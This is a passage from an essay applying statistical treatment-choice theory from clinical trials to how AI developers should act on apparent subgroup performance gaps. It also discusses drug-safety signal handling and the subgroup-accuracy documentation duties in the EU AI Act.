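| True death rate on the drugs | Chance that the test leads to the wrong choice | Expected extra deaths per 1,000 patients, using the test | Expected extra deaths per 1,000, using empirical success |
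|---|---|---|---|
| 15% | 57.4% | 57 | about 4 |
| 20% | 86.8% | 43 | 11 |
| 30% | 0.3% | 0.2 | about 11 |

*The death rate on standard care is 25%, with about 100 patients in each group. The approximate figures use the normal approximation.*

Using the test almost never leads to adopting a harmful drug, but it often leads to rejecting one that would save lives. With 100 patients per group, the largest expected loss across all possible death rates is 0.071 for the test and 0.012 for the empirical success rule. The test would need about 4,000 patients per group to match the rule's result with 100.

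Stricter tests need larger samples to limit the expected loss from a treatment decision. *Clinical trial design enabling ε-optimal treatment rules* (Manski and Tetenov, 2015) calculated how many patients each rule needs to keep that loss within one percentage point, whatever the true rates are. The empirical success rule needs 145 per group, a one-sided test at the 5% level needs 3,488, and a test at the 1% level needs 7,963. *Smaller clinical trials for decision making* reduced the sample from a completed trial and repeated the analysis. The main result became less likely to be significant, but the economic case for adopting the treatment hardly changed.

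Recovery, a much larger British trial, later found that lopinavir and ritonavir, the drugs in the COVID-19 example, did not reduce deaths. Doctors who had chosen the drugs because of the earlier trial's better result would have exposed patients to side effects without benefit, and the table leaves out those side effects. Manski and Tetenov accept that deferring to standard care may be reasonable when doctors know it works well, but in early 2020 doctors did not know this. Manski and Tetenov also defend treating the two options equally only for trials that compare carefully chosen treatments, report every outcome that matters to patients and involve no financial conflict of interest.

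Their argument applies most directly to an AI developer who already has two versions of a system that cost the same to run. Suppose the current version fails on 15 of 50 questions from non-native speakers and the other fails on 11 of 50. The difference is far from significant (p = 0.36), but without other evidence, there is no reason to give these users the version that did worse.

### A separate choice for each slice

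Choosing the better version for every slice brings back the problem of small samples. Manski (2004), in *Statistical Treatment Rules for Heterogeneous Populations*, worked out when trial data are good enough to choose treatments separately for different kinds of patient. The method compares worst cases. For outcomes between 0 and 1, the expected loss from choosing separately is at most

0.303 × the sum, over all groups, of share × √(1/n₁ + 1/n₂),

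where "share" is the group's share of the population, and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of its members who received each treatment. Manski found that surprisingly small samples were enough to favour separate choices, and suggested that researchers pool patients too readily.

The formula can lead to strange choices. Suppose a slice makes up 5% of users, and each version of a system answers 950 questions from other users but only one from the slice. Choosing a version separately for the slice then has an expected loss of at most 3.5 percentage points. Giving everyone the same version could lose five points, in the extreme case where each version is perfect for one set of users and useless for the other. The criterion therefore favors choosing separately, even though one question per version would decide what the whole slice gets.

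The economist Jörg Stoye showed in 2009 that the exact solution is just as strange. Manski's lecture notes, *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, quote Stoye's objection that doctors would hardly ignore everything they had learned from white patients when treating black patients. The problem arises because groups are allowed to differ without limit. In 2012, Stoye limited how much average outcomes could vary between groups. The best rule then ignores the groups if the limit is low enough and treats them separately if it is high enough. Partial pooling deals with the same problem by estimating from the data how much groups vary.

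### Cost divided by benefit

Most repairs cost something, so the developer has to weigh the cost against the chance that the problem is real. Let P be the probability that the slice really has the problem, B the benefit of a repair if it does, and C the cost. Acting is worthwhile on average when P × B is greater than C, so the rule is

act if P > C / B.

Suppose a repair has a downside of 10, counting the engineers' time and any harm to other users, and a benefit of 100 if the system really is failing the subgroup. The developer should make the repair if the probability of a real failure is above 10%. If the repair works only half the time, the expected benefit falls to 50 and the threshold rises to 20%.

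A p-value cannot serve as P, because it is calculated on the assumption that there is no problem. The team's own record is a better source. If 30 of its last 100 flags held up on new questions, 30% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next flag. Partial pooling can also give a probability, such as the 25% chance in the earlier example that a slice's true failure rate was above 15%.

Without either, an evaluator can estimate how common bad slices are and update that estimate with the results. Suppose one slice in ten has a true failure rate of 20%, the rest have 10%, and the evaluation asks 50 questions in each. For a slice with eight failures, the odds that it is bad are

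1/9 × (0.20/0.10)⁸ × (0.80/0.90)⁴² = 0.20,

which is a probability of 17%. With seven failures, the probability is 8%. If the threshold is 10%, the developer should therefore repair any slice with eight or more failures, even though eight failures give a one-sided p-value of only 0.12.

The answer depends heavily on the starting estimate of the share of slices that are bad. If that estimate is one in 100, the developer should wait for 11 failures, about as many as a test at the 0.05 level would require. An estimate that low is often appropriate for slices found in a wide search.

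### Counting the errors over 100 slices

With 50 questions per slice, a test at the 0.05 level has about 41% power to detect a doubled failure rate, and a test at the 0.001 level has about 6%. The table applies these figures to 100 slices, of which ten are bad.

| Rule | Bad slices repaired | Bad slices missed | Needless repairs | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair nothing | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
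| Repair if p < 0.001 | 0.6 | 9.4 | 0.1 | 53 |
| Repair if p < 0.05 | 4.1 | 5.9 | 4.5 | 324 |
| Repair if P > 10% (eight or more failures) | 8.1 | 1.9 | 11 | 619 |
| Repair everything | 10 | 0 | 90 | 0 |

*Each repair costs 10 and brings a benefit of 100 if the slice is bad. The tests are two-sided, and about half of their false flags would be slices that seem better than average. The table counts those as repairs too, which makes the tests look slightly worse than they are.*

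The strict test produces almost no false alarms but misses more than nine of the ten bad slices. At the 0.05 level, about half the flags are false, but acting on them is still much better than repairing everything or nothing. The 10% rule nearly doubles the net benefit, even though most of its repairs are unnecessary.

This advice reverses when repairs are expensive, because a significance threshold that is too strict for a cheap repair can be too lenient for an expensive one. If a repair costs 80, the threshold for acting rises to 80%, and the developer should wait for 12 failures. This rule is stricter than a test at the 0.05 level, and repairing every slice with eight failures would lose about 720.

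Asking more questions is often better than repairing or ignoring a slice. For the slice with eight failures, an immediate repair has an expected net benefit of 0.17 × 100 − 10 = 7. If new questions could show for certain whether the problem was real, the developer would repair the slice only if it was, and the expected net benefit would be 0.17 × 90 = 15. The new questions are therefore worth up to 8, minus the harm to users while they wait.

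Some audits already take the stakes into account. In *A statistical framework for identifying subgroup vulnerability to predictive multiplicity*, a group's score rises with its death rate, but the highest-scoring group had too little data to make the high-priority list. Such a group is a natural first choice for collecting more data.

### How drug regulators treat harm

Drug regulators require less proof to flag a harm than to accept a benefit. To claim a benefit, a company usually has to keep the chance of a false positive at 5% or less, after allowing for multiple tests. For side effects, the ICH E9 guideline favours descriptive statistics and confidence intervals. It allows p-values to flag differences that deserve attention, and treats missing a real harm as usually a greater concern than a false alarm. European guidance from 2002 says that correcting for multiple tests is counterproductive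 when the tests are used to flag possible risks.

Xi and colleagues are stricter. When a trial examines differences in safety as well as benefit, they put all the tests in one family, which makes differences in harm harder to detect. Published trials tend to be less strict about harm. Manski and Tetenov note that articles often report subgroup findings only when they are significant, but discuss side effects without any statistical analysis.

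Once a drug is on sale, regulators look for signals in the reports that doctors and patients send in. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio, the share of a drug's reports that mention a particular reaction divided by the same share for other drugs. If liver failure appears in 2% of the reports about one drug and 0.5% of those about others, the ratio is 4. A ratio like this is a reason to investigate, though it cannot prove that the drug caused the reaction.

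Health agencies sometimes act before an investigation is complete. In July 1999, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommended postponing use of a new rotavirus vaccine after 15 reports of intussusception, a dangerous bowel blockage, in vaccinated babies. The first studies were too small to settle whether the vaccine was responsible. Further research confirmed the risk, and the manufacturer withdrew the vaccine in October.

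Withdrawing the vaccine also had a downside. Rotavirus was killing hundreds of thousands of children a year, mostly in poor countries, where the vaccine might have saved far more lives than it took, and new vaccines did not arrive until 2006. The same evidence could therefore justify withdrawing the vaccine in one country and continuing to use it in another.

### Claim or warning?

There are good reasons to require as much evidence for a claim that an AI system fails a particular group of users as for a claim that a drug works. An auditor can search thousands of groups, and the system may appear to fail some of them by chance. A false report that a medical chatbot fails Black patients might drive them away from something that helps them. Evaluators also know how many questions they asked, whereas regulators who receive reports of side effects rarely know how many people took the drug. Evaluators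 can therefore run a proper test, and a second one may take only a week.

The argument for treating an apparent subgroup failure as a safety signal is that people in the subgroup suffer while everyone else waits for proof. That wait is long when the subgroup is small, and the first response, asking more questions, usually takes little effort. There is also less reason to defer to an existing AI system than to a standard treatment, which may have decades of results behind it, because developers replace AI models every few months.

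The standard of evidence should depend on how the finding will be used. A weak signal is enough to justify a closer look or a temporary precaution. Cherian and Candès similarly accept more errors in flags than in certificates. The standard for a claim of benefit should apply when a developer says that the system works equally well for everyone or that a repair has succeeded, and when a permanent change could make the system worse for other users.

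### Choosing an action

In a drug trial, the second stage determines who gets the treatment. An AI developer has more options, with different drawbacks and benefits. The figures below are invented to illustrate how the required evidence changes.

| Action | Cost | Benefit if the problem is real | Break-even probability | Check on fresh data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collect more questions | 1 | Depends on the decision it informs | None; worthwhile if the answer could change the decision by enough | Use new writers and, if possible, a second grader |
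| Warn users | 1 | 10 | 10% | Do warned users catch more of the errors? |
| Route users to another system or a person | 20 | 80 | 25% | Does the alternative fail less often on new questions from the slice? |
| Retrain | 60 | 150 | 40% | Do failures fall in the slice without rising elsewhere? |
| Restrict use | 40 | 80 | 50% | Are users better off with whatever they use instead? |

The developer should compare the actions instead of taking every one that passes its own threshold. At a probability of 40%, the expected net benefit is 0.40 × 80 − 20 = 12 for routing users elsewhere, 3 for warning them, and 0 for retraining. At 80%, it is 60 for retraining and 44 for routing. Restricting use is never the best choice in this example, but it may be if the failures are dangerous and nothing better is available.

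Evaluators collecting more questions can divide them between user groups with a rule that Manski and Tetenov derived for dividing patients in a trial. To limit the worst expected loss across the whole population, each group's sample should be proportional to its population share raised to the power 2/3. A group with 5% of users would then get about 12% of the questions. If the aim is to protect every group equally well, each should get the same number.

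Before routing some users to another system, the developer should also check whether that system would be better for everyone. In the ACTG 175 trial, the effects seemed to differ between patients, but the best treatment rule still gave nearly everyone a combination of drugs. Similarly, if the other system fails less often in every subgroup and costs no more, the developer should switch all users to it.

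Sometimes more questions of the same kind would not show which system is better, for example because the grader may be biased. Manski's lecture notes give a rule for splitting users between two options in such cases:

share sent to the alternative = G / (G + L),

where G is the most that users could gain by switching and L is the most they could lose. If the alternative might be up to 15 points better or up to five points worse, it should get 75% of the slice. The average loss can then be at most 3.75 points, compared with five if everyone switched and 15 if nobody did. If the developer assigns users at random and measures the results in a way that avoids the suspect grader, the split is also a trial.

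After retraining, the developer should test both the old and the new version on new questions, because the original gap was probably exaggerated. Detecting a fall in the failure rate from 20% to 10% with 80% power takes about 200 new questions for each version. Giving both versions the same questions usually reduces that number. The developer should also test how well the new version performs for other users, since retraining can lower performance for them.

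### Who gains from a strict gate

When the developer writes the evaluation report, a strict significance threshold gives it a reason to test less. Suppose it tests 100 slices with 50 questions each and reports only gaps with a p-value below 0.001, and ten of the slices have double the normal failure rate. If the tests are independent, there is a 54% chance that the report mentions none of the ten. With 25 questions per slice, the chance of detecting each one falls to 2%, and the chance that the report mentions none of them rises to 82%.

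A drug company that runs too small a trial usually fails to show that its drug works, so the company itself loses. When an AI developer runs too small a test for subgroup differences, its users are harmed instead. Manski and Tetenov's conditions for treating two options equally are also not met, because the developer has a financial interest in the result and may not report every outcome.

Critics have interests too, since a rival company or a campaign group may gain from a false alarm. Requiring a significant test would offer some protection against that. But a report can still list every subgroup's results and sample size, and require the test only for its conclusions. Readers can then see which subgroups had too few questions, and an outside body could set a minimum number.

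### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act comes close to requiring that such a list be kept, but not that it be published. For high-risk systems, such as those that companies use to screen job applicants, the European Commission's online copy of Annex IV says the technical documentation must include "the degrees of accuracy for specific persons or groups of persons" on whom the system is intended to be used. This passage makes no exception for differences that are not statistically significant. *Annex IV* (European Parliament and Council, 2024) also requires the documentation to cover the metrics used to measure potentially discriminatory impacts, along with test logs and all test reports, dated and signed.

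Most of this goes to regulators. *Annex IV (Technical Documentation)*, a compliance guide, describes a file that providers maintain and produce on request. Providers who decide that a system on the Act's list of high-risk uses is not high-risk must document that assessment too. Hannes Snellman's *Chapter III*, a law firm's copy of the rules, shows that authorities can ask to see it.

Organizations that deploy a high-risk system get less information. Article 13 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for use to give the system's performance for specific groups "when appropriate". Under the original 2024 text, many providers must also put these instructions in a public EU database, so some subgroup results could become public. But the developer has some discretion over which groups to test and how many examples to use, and could read "when appropriate" as allowing it to omit an uncertain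 result.

The duties have also been postponed. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that an amendment gives providers of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III until 2 December 2027 to comply, and that another set of high-risk deadlines has moved to August 2028. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research service briefing updated in October 2026, the whole Act is expected to be in effect in 2028. Until the Annex III deadline, these provisions do not require a developer who finds a suspicious gap in a hiring system to record it.
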